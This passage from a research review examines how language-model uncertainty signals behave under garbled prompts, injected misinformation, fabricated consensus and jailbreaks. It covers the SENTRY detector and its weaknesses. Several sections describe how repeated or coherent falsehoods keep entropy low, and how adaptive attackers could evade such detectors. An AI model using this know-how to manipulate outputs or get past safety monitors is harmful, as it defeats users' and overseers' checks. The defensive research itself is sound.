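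LLaDA's error count in this test does not match the main results. The test lists 232 errors on 400 prompts, an accuracy of 0.42, but the main results give an accuracy of 0.372, which implies about 251 errors. The prompts were probably the same, because LLaMA's 274 errors match its accuracy of 0.315. LLaDA's confidence also differs. Its mean was 0.983 on wrong answers and 0.986 on right ones, both above the 0.982 reported for all answers together, and all 232 errors had a confidence of at least 0.95, compared with 99.2% of errors in the main results. Yadav and colleagues do not explain the mismatch, but most likely they ran LLaDA again with slightly different settings and scored the new answers. A difference of 19 errors would not change the comparison much.

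The result only partly supports the repair explanation. If LLaDA had silently settled on one repaired version of each problem and solved it, solving its own explicit rewrite should usually give the same wrong answer. This happened for about a quarter of the errors. For half of them, the new answer was neither the original wrong answer nor the right one. The test may underestimate silent repair, because an explicit rewrite can differ from what the model does internally and because LLaDA makes many mistakes even on clean problems. Still, a model's ability to restate a problem on request does not show that it did so before answering.

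The disagreement between samples is also evidence against LLaDA having confidently corrected each prompt in one way. If it had, and had solved the corrected problems reliably, its later answers would have matched the first. They often did not, either because it interpreted the prompt differently each time or because it made different mistakes in the solution.

Much of LLaDA's behaviour can be explained more simply by a confidence score that is always close to the maximum, whether or not the prompt is garbled. All of its errors on clean prompts, which needed no repair, also had a confidence above 0.95. Yadav and colleagues also state that LLaMA's confidence reflects the need for repair. But their test compares right and wrong answers to noisy prompts, so it can't isolate the effect of a repair, and the difference they found was only 0.014.

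Asking a model to repair the prompt before solving it has mixed results. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B do this on GSM8K, it recovered half of the accuracy lost to wrong keys but none of that lost to swapped characters. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, rewriting lowered accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model changed parts of the passage that the question depended on. A spell-checker recovered 13% of the loss from wrong keys on GSM8K and increased the loss from swaps. Neither method can detect swapped digits in a number, because 84 is as valid as 48.

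Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, looked for signs that a network repairs damaged input internally. They trained two very small transformers (the usual language model design, here without some of its standard layers) only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then overwrote some of the numbers and checked whether the model still predicted the next one. The larger model was right 95% of the time with zeros in 10% of the positions, 67% with zeros in 30%, and 23% with zeros in half.

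Garg and Beck also tested five pretrained models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on ARC, SQuAD passages and common-sense questions. They deleted words, replaced them with function words such as "the", scrambled letters inside words or inserted irrelevant sentences, but left the answer options and the answer itself intact. One science question began "George wnats to wram his hndas quickly". They count a prompt as repaired if the model still gives the right answer.

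To find where in the network the repair happens, the researchers ran the damaged prompt, replaced the hidden states at some positions with those from the clean prompt, and measured how much the score of the right answer changed. In the first layer of the ten-layer sequence model, replacing the states at damaged positions had about 20 times more effect than replacing those at intact ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions had more effect, and in the late layers almost all the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

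This is good evidence about where the effect of the damage travels, but weaker evidence that the model reconstructs the original words. A left-to-right transformer computes its prediction from the final position, so anything that affects the answer has to reach that position by the last layer, whether or not the model has repaired the words. A right answer doesn't prove that the model repaired them either. With half its words replaced, the question about George still contains "warm" and "rubbing", so "dry palms" is a sensible choice from the options even without knowing who George is.

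Earlier work is consistent with this but does not settle the question. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identified neurons that respond to typos and attributed much of the repair to the early middle layers. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on misspelled text, but usually lowered it about as much on clean text, so they may not be specialised for typos. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) also named implicit noise removal as a key reason models tolerate garbled characters, but did not trace it to particular parts of the network.

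Garg and Beck found that repair failed more often as damage increased. Deleting or replacing words did the most harm, scrambling letters did less, and adding irrelevant sentences did the least. Questions about SQuAD passages were the most sensitive to damage. In the larger sequence model, the cosine similarity between the final hidden states and their clean values was about 0.95 when the answer was right and about 0.40 when it was wrong. In the pretrained models, mild damage often left the hidden states close to their clean values whether the answer was right or wrong.

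Damage to these sequences and passages is easier to repair than damage to a maths problem. Forty numbers that follow one rule contain enough information to restore a missing one, whereas a word problem usually states each quantity once. The experiments make it more plausible that models recover from misspelled prompts, but Garg and Beck did not record the models' output probabilities, so the results do not show whether a model is confident after a wrong repair.

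A probe on the first layer's hidden state predicted whether the model would fail, without using the clean prompt and before the model had written anything. Its average AUROC was 0.78. Between 58% and 77% of the prompts it ranked in the riskiest tenth led to a wrong answer, depending on the model. However, the prompts ranged from lightly damaged to almost entirely damaged, so the probe may have succeeded partly by measuring how severe the damage was.

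## Prompts that contain false or hostile text

Unlike garbled spelling, a false statement can look like any other sentence. If someone changes the speed in the train problem from 60 to 90 km/h, the model cannot detect the change. Trivia questions test entropy more fairly, because the model may have learned the true answer that the prompt contradicts.

### The same falsehood, once and ten times

Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, gave four models 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and kept the ones each model answered correctly. They then put a false or unrelated sentence in front of each question. For the question of who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the false sentence named Alfred Hitchcock instead of Stanley Kubrick, and the unrelated one was about the development of video recorders. The models, all now old, answered each prompt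 ten times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No added text | Unrelated sentence | False sentence | False sentence ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2 | 91.4 | 78.1 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 86.6 | 51.6 | 26.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 82.9 | 73.4 | 35.9 | 15.8 |

An instruction to give the true answer helped GPT-4o, which then got 81.0% right after ten repetitions, but raised Mistral only to 30.1%.

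Fastowski and Kasneci measured uncertainty by token confidence, perplexity (one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities) and mean token entropy (calculated from the ten most probable tokens at each step). They report that uncertainty rose by up to 56.6% when false information led to a wrong answer, but that repeating the falsehood lowered it to 52.8% below its level on prompts with no false text.

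They do not say what the 56.6% figure is relative to. It is probably relative to correct answers, because they also found that wrong answers had lower entropy after a false sentence than on the clean prompt. If so, the two percentages have different baselines and do not describe a rise followed by a fall.

Wrong answers on clean prompts are also hard to compare with wrong answers after a false sentence is added, because the questions differ. On clean prompts, GPT-4o got only about ten of its selected questions wrong in a typical run, and Mistral got none wrong with the same instruction. These errors come from questions on which the model was already uncertain. With a false sentence in the prompt, the errors include many questions that the model normally answers with confidence.

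Unrelated sentences produced the highest uncertainty, especially on wrong answers, but they caused the fewest errors. On correct answers, the added text hardly changed uncertainty. With the basic instruction, each model's average token confidence differed by at most 0.01 between clean, false and unrelated prompts.

A simple calculation shows why repetition could first raise entropy and then lower it. Suppose the model divides its probability between the answer it learned and the false answer in the prompt, and gives the false one a share w. The entropy is

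H = −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w)

The entropy is 0.20 nats at w = 0.05, rises to 0.69 at w = 0.5, and returns to 0.20 at w = 0.95. If each repetition increases w, entropy is highest when the two answers are equally likely and falls as the false one becomes more likely than the other. An example about Rambo's first name fits this pattern. Repeating a false name made GPT-3.5 less certain of its correct answer, but made Mistral and LLaMA switch to a wrong one.

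Fastowski and Kasneci conclude that uncertainty is not suitable for detecting deliberate misinformation. A single false sentence may raise the model's uncertainty, but someone can lower it again by repeating the sentence.

### Three ways to alter a question

A year later, the same group reached a more favourable conclusion in *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025). They imagined an intermediary who changes a user's question before it reaches the model. They tested seven models on 3,000 questions from three datasets, again keeping only the questions that each model could answer. The first change added an instruction to answer incorrectly. The second added a false statement about the subject of the question, such as that Angola gained independence from Spain rather than Portugal. The third added a statement taken from a different question.

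On average, the instruction made models answer 55.3% of the questions wrongly, the false statement 42.9% and the unrelated statement 26.3%. For four of the models, the table shows accuracy on TriviaQA in percent and mean token entropy over all answers.

| Model | Accuracy: instruction | Accuracy: false | Accuracy: unrelated | Entropy: clean | Entropy: instruction | Entropy: false | Entropy: unrelated |
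|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 75.1 | 61.2 | 82.0 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.5 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 27.5 | 36.4 | 70.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 56.8 | 30.8 | 76.4 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The false statement caused many errors with little or no rise in entropy. Phi-3.5-mini got more than two thirds of the questions wrong, but its mean entropy fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Mistral-7B got 58% wrong while its entropy fell from 0.34 to 0.30. For all four models in the table, the unrelated statement caused fewer errors than the false one but raised entropy more, so an entropy threshold would flag it more often.

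LLaMA-3-8B, however, made more errors after unrelated statements than after false ones on all three datasets. GPT-4o still answered 93.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly after false statements, but only 74.9% of HotpotQA questions, which often combine several facts.

The instruction to answer incorrectly more than doubled entropy for every model in the table, but this does not necessarily mean that the models were in doubt. A trivia question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that follows the instruction has many options, whereas a false statement supplies one particular wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini followed the instruction most readily, with an average accuracy of 14.7%, and its entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.18 to 0.94.

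Fastowski and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell altered questions from unaltered ones using only the three uncertainty scores. The average AUROC was 0.948 for the instruction, 0.867 for false statements and 0.89 for unrelated ones. A single classifier for all three kinds of change did worse, which makes sense because they affect entropy by different amounts.

The 0.867 for false statements is surprisingly high given how little the averages moved. A classifier can detect changes in the spread of the scores, or in how they combine, even when the averages barely change. But the researchers also generated synthetic examples to balance the data, and they do not clearly say whether they did this before setting aside the test set. If they did, test examples that resemble training examples could have inflated the result. The classifiers detect only whether someone altered the question,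 not whether the answer is wrong.

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The later one did not test repetition, which had lowered uncertainty in the earlier one, and its best detection result was for an instruction that allows many possible answers. Fastowski and colleagues also warn that attackers could adapt their changes to avoid raising uncertainty.

### A fabricated consensus

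Neither study shows whether a model's certainty on a clean prompt predicts how well it will resist false text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model, had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They asked each question again after an invented exchange in which other AI systems all supported the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

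Thirty correct answers in a row are good evidence that the model answers the original prompt reliably, since a model with a 0.9 probability of answering correctly would get all 30 right only about 4% of the time. But all 30 samples come from the answer distribution for that prompt, and adding the invented exchange creates a new prompt with a different distribution. Zero answer entropy on the original prompt does not constrain the entropy or the most likely answer on the new one.

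Perfect agreement among samples also hides differences in the model's confidence. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one are 5 for one question and 12 for another. The right answer then has a probability of 0.993 for the first question and more than 0.99999 for the second, so 30 samples per question will probably all be correct and won't reliably show the difference. If a false consensus then shifts the log-odds by 7 towards the wrong answer, the probability falls to 0.12 for the first question but only to 0.993 for the second.

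Xu and colleagues give a different explanation, that the model knows some correct answers as isolated facts, with little related knowledge. In one example, the model always named Belfast as the city in Waldo County, Maine, where a certain railway began. But when asked separately whether Belfast was in Waldo County, it said no. It then changed its answer about the railway when given a passage stating that Burnham Junction, the other end of the line, was in the county.

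To measure this, they asked several related questions about each fact and calculated

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding shares for m related questions. In their main tests, they again used only questions with perfect agreement. When a single piece of misleading text simulated peer pressure, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 70.8% on the 35% of questions with the lowest scores and to 82.4% on the 35% with the highest. The other three models showed similar gaps.

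The score therefore contains information that perfect agreement does not, although a high score did not guarantee stability. It may also partly measure how well known a fact is. When another model rated popularity from 1 to 10, the typical high-scoring question received about 7 and the typical low-scoring one about 4.

The fall to 33.8% is close to the largest that Xu and colleagues found. In a later test with unanimous wrong answers, the same model still answered 62% of low-scoring questions and 81% of high-scoring ones correctly. The later questions had been filtered more to remove ambiguity, which may explain part of the difference. Including one correct answer among the wrong ones improved accuracy considerably.

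The results show that low entropy on a clean prompt does not guarantee stability, but they do not show what happened to entropy after the false consensus. If the model answered every question correctly 33.8% of the time and gave one wrong answer otherwise, answer entropy would be 0.64 nats. If it always answered about a third of the questions correctly and always gave the same wrong answer to each of the others, entropy would be zero. Accuracy would be the same in both cases, but entropy would signal the errors only in the first.

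### Entropy as a detector of hostile prompts

Entropy looks more useful against jailbreaks, another kind of hostile text, which try to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) presents a jailbreak detector called SENTRY. It relies on the expectation that a model is fairly certain when it answers a harmless request or refuses an openly harmful one, but less certain when a jailbreak leads it into an unusual response.

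SENTRY examines only the first ten tokens of the response. Its score is

score = Σ rᵢ × (−log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the token the model produced at step i and rᵢ is that token's share of the total relevance. To estimate relevance, SENTRY removes the token from its sentence and measures how much the meaning changes, using a standard set of word vectors. Although the title refers to predictive entropy, the score uses only the tokens the model produced, so it is a weighted form of token confidence.

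Weighting tokens by relevance reduces the dilution of uncertain tokens that occurs in a plain average. Suppose nine tokens are almost certain and the tenth has a probability of 0.2. The plain average of their negative log-probabilities is 0.16 nats, but if the uncertain token carries 40% of the relevance, the weighted average is 0.64 nats.

The main test used 50 harmless prompts, 50 openly harmful requests and 50 jailbreak versions of harmful requests. Rubenbauer and colleagues set the threshold for each model at the 75th percentile of its scores on the harmless prompts. The first three columns of the table give the average of the middle half of the scores. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were successful attacks.

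| Model | Harmless | Openly harmful | Jailbreak | Attacks detected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 98% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 98% | 53% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 77% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 68% | 82% |
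| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 33% | 70% |

Detection was excellent on the four Llama models. The lower rates for Mistral and DeepSeek may be partly due to the evaluation method. Both models answered most of the openly harmful requests, and the evaluation appears to count those answers as successful attacks too, even though the scores for these requests were close to those for harmless prompts. Jailbreaks did not raise the score at all on Vicuna, which Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute to its weak safety training.

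The relevance weights improved precision on some models. An unweighted average also detected every attack on Llama 3 8B, but with a precision of 53% instead of 72%. The two methods performed equally well on Llama 2, and the unweighted average did better on Vicuna. SENTRY also outperformed Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, on most of the models. However, Llama Guard had only ten tokens of each response, too few for it to work well.

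The false-alarm rate is high. Rubenbauer and colleagues do not report it directly, but they set their threshold to flag a quarter of the harmless prompts. For Llama 3 8B, the precision and detection rate imply about 19 false alarms among the 100 prompts that were not jailbreaks, and for Llama 3.2 3B, about 40 among the 103 prompts that were not successful attacks.

These rates matter more in practice, where attacks are much rarer than in the test. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a detector that caught every attack but had a 19% false-alarm rate would raise about 190 false alarms for each real attack. The detector could trigger a second, more careful check, but a system that blocked every flagged prompt would be unusable.

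The threshold may not transfer to other harmless prompts either. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.21, the 75th percentile on the 50 harmless prompts. In a larger sample of up to 2,000 prompts, the ones the model did not refuse had a typical score of 0.24, so the original threshold would probably flag more than half of them. Some of these prompts may have been harmful requests that the model answered, but the difference is still hard to reconcile with the claim that 50 prompts generalise fairly well. A threshold of 0.34, the larger sample's 75th percentile, would miss about a quarter of the jailbreaks.

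It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from hostility and how much from unusual text. The jailbreaks differed in form from the openly harmful requests, but Rubenbauer and colleagues did not make the same changes to harmless requests. SENTRY might therefore be detecting unusual wording that would also raise the score of a harmless prompt.

The researchers did not test SENTRY against attackers who know how it works. They list this as a limitation and warn that such attackers could write prompts that keep the score low. The high detection rates therefore apply to attackers who do not try to evade the detector.

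Someone who can add text to a prompt may be able to manipulate the uncertainty estimate as well as the answer. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini with trivia and maths questions. They compared up to 19 methods using the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves as a system withholds its least certain answers. Most methods performed about as well as before when the researchers added typos or earlier conversation, but many did significantly worse when the added text was designed to interfere with the estimates.

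The losses were largest for probability-based methods (which include entropy) on GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare the content of several sampled answers lost less. The ratio depends on the order of the scores, so the added text must have done more than raise the model's confidence in every answer equally.

### Why a coherent falsehood can leave entropy low

Unrelated or incoherent text doesn't suggest any particular alternative to the answer the model would otherwise give, so if it has any effect, it is likely to spread some of that answer's probability over several others. A coherent falsehood can move the probability to one other answer.

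Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on the clean prompt and one wrong answer 0.05, for an entropy of 0.20 nats. Unrelated text might lower the right answer's probability to 0.85 and spread the remaining 0.15 evenly over five other answers. This raises entropy to 0.66 nats, although the model will still usually be right. A false statement might instead swap the two original probabilities, which leaves entropy at 0.20 nats. The Munich results for Mistral-Nemo fit this pattern.

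A coherent falsehood in the prompt can still raise entropy while the model splits probability between the false answer and the one it learned in training. Once the probability has shifted fully to the false answer, the effect is the same as that of a learned misconception.

Incoherent text does not always raise entropy either. The early classifiers stayed confident on shuffled sentences, partly because the words still indicated one label. Entropy depends on whether the text leaves several answers plausible. A false document that answers the question clearly can leave fewer plausible answers than a true but vague one, so a system that selects sources by how much they reduce entropy could choose the false one.

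## Signals tested where entropy falls short

Entropy describes one model's distribution for one prompt, so a single strong guess or a coherent falsehood can leave it low. Repeated sampling worked well on garbled maths problems, but it draws from the same distribution and cannot expose a wrong answer that the model gives every time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested both signals on answers from instruction-tuned models with a token confidence of at least 0.95. Agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. Entropy did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so the small probability left for other tokens still carried some information.

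If sampling again doesn't help, the remaining options are to change the model or to change the prompt.

### Confident adapters with different answers

An adapter is a set of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen language model. Adapters are small enough that developers can train several and compare their answers.

Suppose the question about a 180-kilometre train journey lacks the speed, and five adapters answer it. Two put 0.96 on three hours, two put 0.96 on two hours, and the fifth puts 0.96 on four hours. Each puts 0.02 on each of the other two answers. Every adapter then has an entropy of 0.20 nats and would pass a limit of 0.5 nats. The average of the five distributions is 0.396, 0.396 and 0.208, which has an entropy of 1.06 nats. The usual measure of the disagreement is mutual information, the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

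I = H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ) = 1.06 − 0.20 = 0.86 nats

where pₘ is the distribution from adapter m. If all five adapters had instead given the three answers 0.396, 0.396 and 0.208, the entropy of the average would be the same 1.06 nats, but the mutual information would be zero. Averaging hides whether the adapters disagree or share the same doubt.

### Lower and upper probabilities

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, avoid averaging. They treat the adapters' distributions as a "credal set", a term from statistics for a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible. Each candidate answer a gets two probabilities:

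lower(a) = min pₘ(a), upper(a) = max pₘ(a)

The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other candidate. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that this comparison does not rule out. In the train example, each answer has a lower probability of 0.02 and an upper probability of 0.96, so the system returns all three. To rank prompts, Manchingal and colleagues use one minus the lower probability of the leading answer, or 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 in this example.

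The rule needs no threshold, but it only checks whether the adapters agree, not whether they are confident. If all five adapters gave three answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, the lower and upper probabilities would coincide and the system would commit to the first answer, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right. This seems to be rare in practice. On more than 98% of open-ended prompts, the rule made the same decision as one that requires a lower probability of at least 0.5.

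Open-ended answers need an extra step because adapters can disagree about wording alone. One test question asked what families make for Diwali. The probability of "special" as the first token ranged from 0.029 to 0.938 across adapters, mainly because some gave more probability to the capitalized "Special". The system therefore writes out candidate answers, uses every adapter to judge which ones mean the same, and adds up the probabilities within each meaning. Five candidates, including the correct "special holiday meals", formed one meaning with a probability of 0.776 to 0.872, depending on the adapter. The system also adds the probability of the answers it never wrote out to each upper bound, which makes it more cautious when the search has missed a lot of probability. In this case, it committed to the right answer.

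### Prompts with the wrong passage

Manchingal and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained five adapters for each model and dataset, except for ARC, where they reused the OpenBookQA adapters. The five adapters differed in training samples, learning rate, size and which parts of the model they modified.

To corrupt a prompt that contained evidence, they replaced or altered the evidence and left the question alone. The evidence was the passages in TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a text, and the supporting facts in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. ARC and a version of TriviaQA without passages contain no evidence, so there they replaced the question. They then tested how well each signal separated corrupted prompts from intact ones. The table gives the AUROC for the two datasets with passages.

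| Signal | CoQA, Gemma | CoQA, Llama | CoQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Gemma | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, original model | 0.739 | 0.669 | 0.557 | 0.568 | 0.717 | 0.528 |
| Entropy, average of adapters | 0.830 | 0.837 | 0.797 | 0.683 | 0.817 | 0.749 |
| Mutual information | 0.854 | 0.863 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.824 | 0.836 |
| Lower probability | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.793 | 0.882 | 0.844 | 0.791 |

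The lower probability has a large lead only for Gemma on TriviaQA, where its AUROC is 0.159 higher than that of mutual information. With 250 intact and 250 corrupted prompts, an AUROC near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.016, so the lower probability's leads on CoQA could be due to chance. For Qwen, mutual information is ahead on TriviaQA, and the entropy of the average is very slightly ahead on CoQA. For Llama on TriviaQA, semantic entropy and two methods that sample random variations of a single adapter score a little higher than the lower probability.

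All three signals that use several adapters beat the original model's entropy in every column, and Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that the set of adapters matters more for detection than how the signal is computed from it. But the original model had no training on these tasks, so some of the gain may come from fine-tuning rather than from disagreement between adapters. The two methods that vary a single adapter scored about 0.83 on CoQA with Gemma, the same as the average of five separately trained adapters. On ARC they were close to chance, at 0.512 and 0.528, while the average of five reached 0.742. Training adapters separately therefore seems to improve detection on ARC but to add little on CoQA.

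Detecting a corrupted prompt is also a different task from detecting a wrong answer. On intact TriviaQA prompts, the entropy of the original Gemma model separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.850, as high as the lower probability. Its AUROC for detecting corrupted TriviaQA prompts was only 0.568. Some of these prompts did not need a warning, because the models had learned many of the answers in training. The adapters' leading answer was still right on 56% to 67% of TriviaQA questions with the wrong passage, compared with 76% to 86% with the right one. Withholding every answer to a corrupted prompt would therefore discard many correct answers. On CoQA, corruption reduced accuracy from between 74% and 78% to between 12% and 14%, so a corrupted prompt usually meant a wrong answer.

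The commitment rule worked well on CoQA. Under it, the models answered 31% to 48% of the intact prompts, depending on the model, but only 4% to 8% of the corrupted ones. TriviaQA is a less useful test because the models answered at most 6% of the intact prompts there.

The rule's main weakness appears in the few corrupted CoQA prompts that it answered. The percentages imply 37 such answers across the three models, about 26 of them wrong. In those wrong cases, the adapters all gave the same answer. Because they share one underlying model, they can also share its usual guess about a missing fact. Manchingal and colleagues point out that agreement among the adapters cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

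Comparing answers from separate models is a possible remedy. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines the variation among one model's answers with the differences in meaning between models' answers, using only the text they produce. This combination outperformed methods based on one model's samples across a wide range of datasets. But according to the paper, disagreement underestimates the uncertainty when models trained on similar data make the same guess. Models can also disagree without any of them being wrong when a question has several correct answers.

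### When averaging adapters backfires

Averaging several adapters can make entropy a worse signal of error. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, fine-tuned MedGemma-4B to answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, then tested it on a different dataset, PadChest. Entropy from a single adapter detected that adapter's errors with an AUROC of 0.862, while entropy from the average of five adapters scored 0.751.

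The main problem was that the adapters varied so much in quality. Their individual accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92%, and averaging their probabilities gave 72.6% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for the single adapter. The comparison favours the single adapter, which happened to be one of the best on the new images. A developer could not have picked it out from the results on MIMIC-CXR, where its accuracy was 80.6%, in a range from 77.6% to 87.2%. The average of five was better than the single adapter on every measure there. Whether an ensemble helps therefore depends on how good its members are on the data in use, which is hard to know without labelled examples from the new source.

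### Asking the same question in other words

The second approach keeps the same model and rewords the prompt. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that a model may give different answers to two questions with the same meaning, so its entropy on one wording reflects that wording as well as the question. They reworded each question, for example changing "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" to "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?", then sampled answers to each wording and pooled them.

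They also proposed a measure that avoids sorting answers into separate groups. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and adds up the variance of those numbers. The total splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within wordings + variance between wordings

The second part measures how much the model's answers depend on the wording. The table shows the AUROC for detecting GPT-3.5's wrong answers when all 12 samples came from one wording and when three came from each of four wordings.

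| Signal | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, four wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.544 | 0.541 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.801 | 0.831 | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| Total variance | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.692 | 0.711 |

Because the number of samples is fixed, the gains come from the variety of wordings. On TriviaQA, six answers to six different wordings gave semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.803, about the same as 12 answers to a single wording. Rewording can halve the number of answers needed, although a person or model still has to write the paraphrases. On Natural Questions, plain answer entropy was barely better than chance and did not improve with rewording, possibly because it counts each phrasing of an answer separately.

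These models are now old, but the difference between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 may still be relevant. Spreading 12 samples over six wordings of each question raised the AUROC of total variance on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training may make models more sensitive to wording. If so, paraphrasing should help most with the post-trained models that people use.

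### Predicting flips from a single pass

Entropy on one wording of a question can indicate whether another wording would change the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this on the X-ray questions, using about five paraphrases of each PadChest question. They counted a flip if any paraphrase changed the answer from yes to no or from no to yes. Entropy on the original question predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.823 on PadChest and 0.821 on MIMIC-CXR. Results were similar for five separately trained adapters and for a second model, LLaVA-RAD-7B.

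The reason is simple when there are only two answers. If z₊ and z₋ are the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", the probability of "Yes" is

p = σ(z₊ − z₋)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62 and an entropy of 0.66 nats, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98 and 0.09 nats. If a paraphrase lowers the gap by 1, the first answer flips and the second does not. High entropy therefore identifies the answers that a small change can reverse.

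Entropy from a single pass provides much of the information that would otherwise take several more passes, which is good evidence in its favour. Across all the PadChest questions, 8.6% of the answers were wrong and 12.1% flipped when the question was paraphrased. When the system answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, those shares dropped to 3.3% and 5.7%. But these rates imply that it still answered more than a third of the questions that flipped. Some paraphrases evidently change the scores a lot, and a single pass cannot identify them.

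Some of the flips may also be reasonable, because the paraphrases are not always equivalent to the original questions. The paraphrases come from *PSF-Med* (2026), whose examples reword a question about pneumothorax as one about "a collapsed lung" and a question about atelectasis as one about "lung collapse". Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, while atelectasis is a loss of air from the lung tissue, so a model that changes its answer may have read the new question as being about the other condition. Sadanandan and Behzadan removed paraphrases that changed the type of question, such as from "Is X present?" to "Can you rule out X?", and the AUROC hardly changed. That filter would not necessarily remove loose synonyms, and only 28 of the 861 PadChest questions had a paraphrase that a clinician had individually reviewed.

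### Why a missing fact survives rewording

These paraphrase experiments used intact questions. When a question is missing a fact, a faithful paraphrase is missing it too. Asked "What does AFC stand for?" without the accompanying passage, van Buuren's model always named the wrong organisation. The paraphrase "What is AFC short for?" doesn't specify which AFC the user means either, so it gives the model no new basis for a different answer.

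The same applies to the model that puts probability 0.9 on 60 km/h when the train's speed is missing. If it gives the same distribution for each of four wordings, the pooled answers still have an entropy of 0.39 nats and the variance between wordings is zero. Paraphrasing exposes the missing speed only if the model's guess depends on the wording. For instance, "express" might suggest a faster train than "train" does, but that paraphrase adds information that was not in the question.

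Other kinds of damage can also survive paraphrasing. A faithful paraphrase of a prompt that states a false speed repeats the false speed. If the prompt is garbled, the paraphrasing model has to reconstruct the original meaning, and every paraphrase may contain the same mistake.

A better test would vary the missing content. Manchingal and colleagues mention a related method, input clarification ensembling, which compares answers to several clarified versions of a question. One version of the AFC question could specify American football and another Asian football, and the two answers would differ even if the model gave each with high confidence. This works only if the clarifications cover more than one meaning. If they all use the meaning the model already assumes, the method won't detect that the question was missing information.

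### Adding noise on purpose

A developer can test in advance whether a model is suited to a task, instead of checking individual answers. *Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) proposes such a test for model judges, which are language models that label data or grade other systems' output. The test assumes that a judge that relies on its input should do worse as noise destroys the information in it.

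The procedure starts with labelled examples and adds noise at several levels, with five repetitions at each level. It then fits a straight line to the results:

performance = β₀ + β₁ × noise + error

The judge counts as responding to noise if β₁ is significantly below zero at the 5% level. If it isn't, Khomiakov and Frellsen take that as a reason not to trust the judge on that task.

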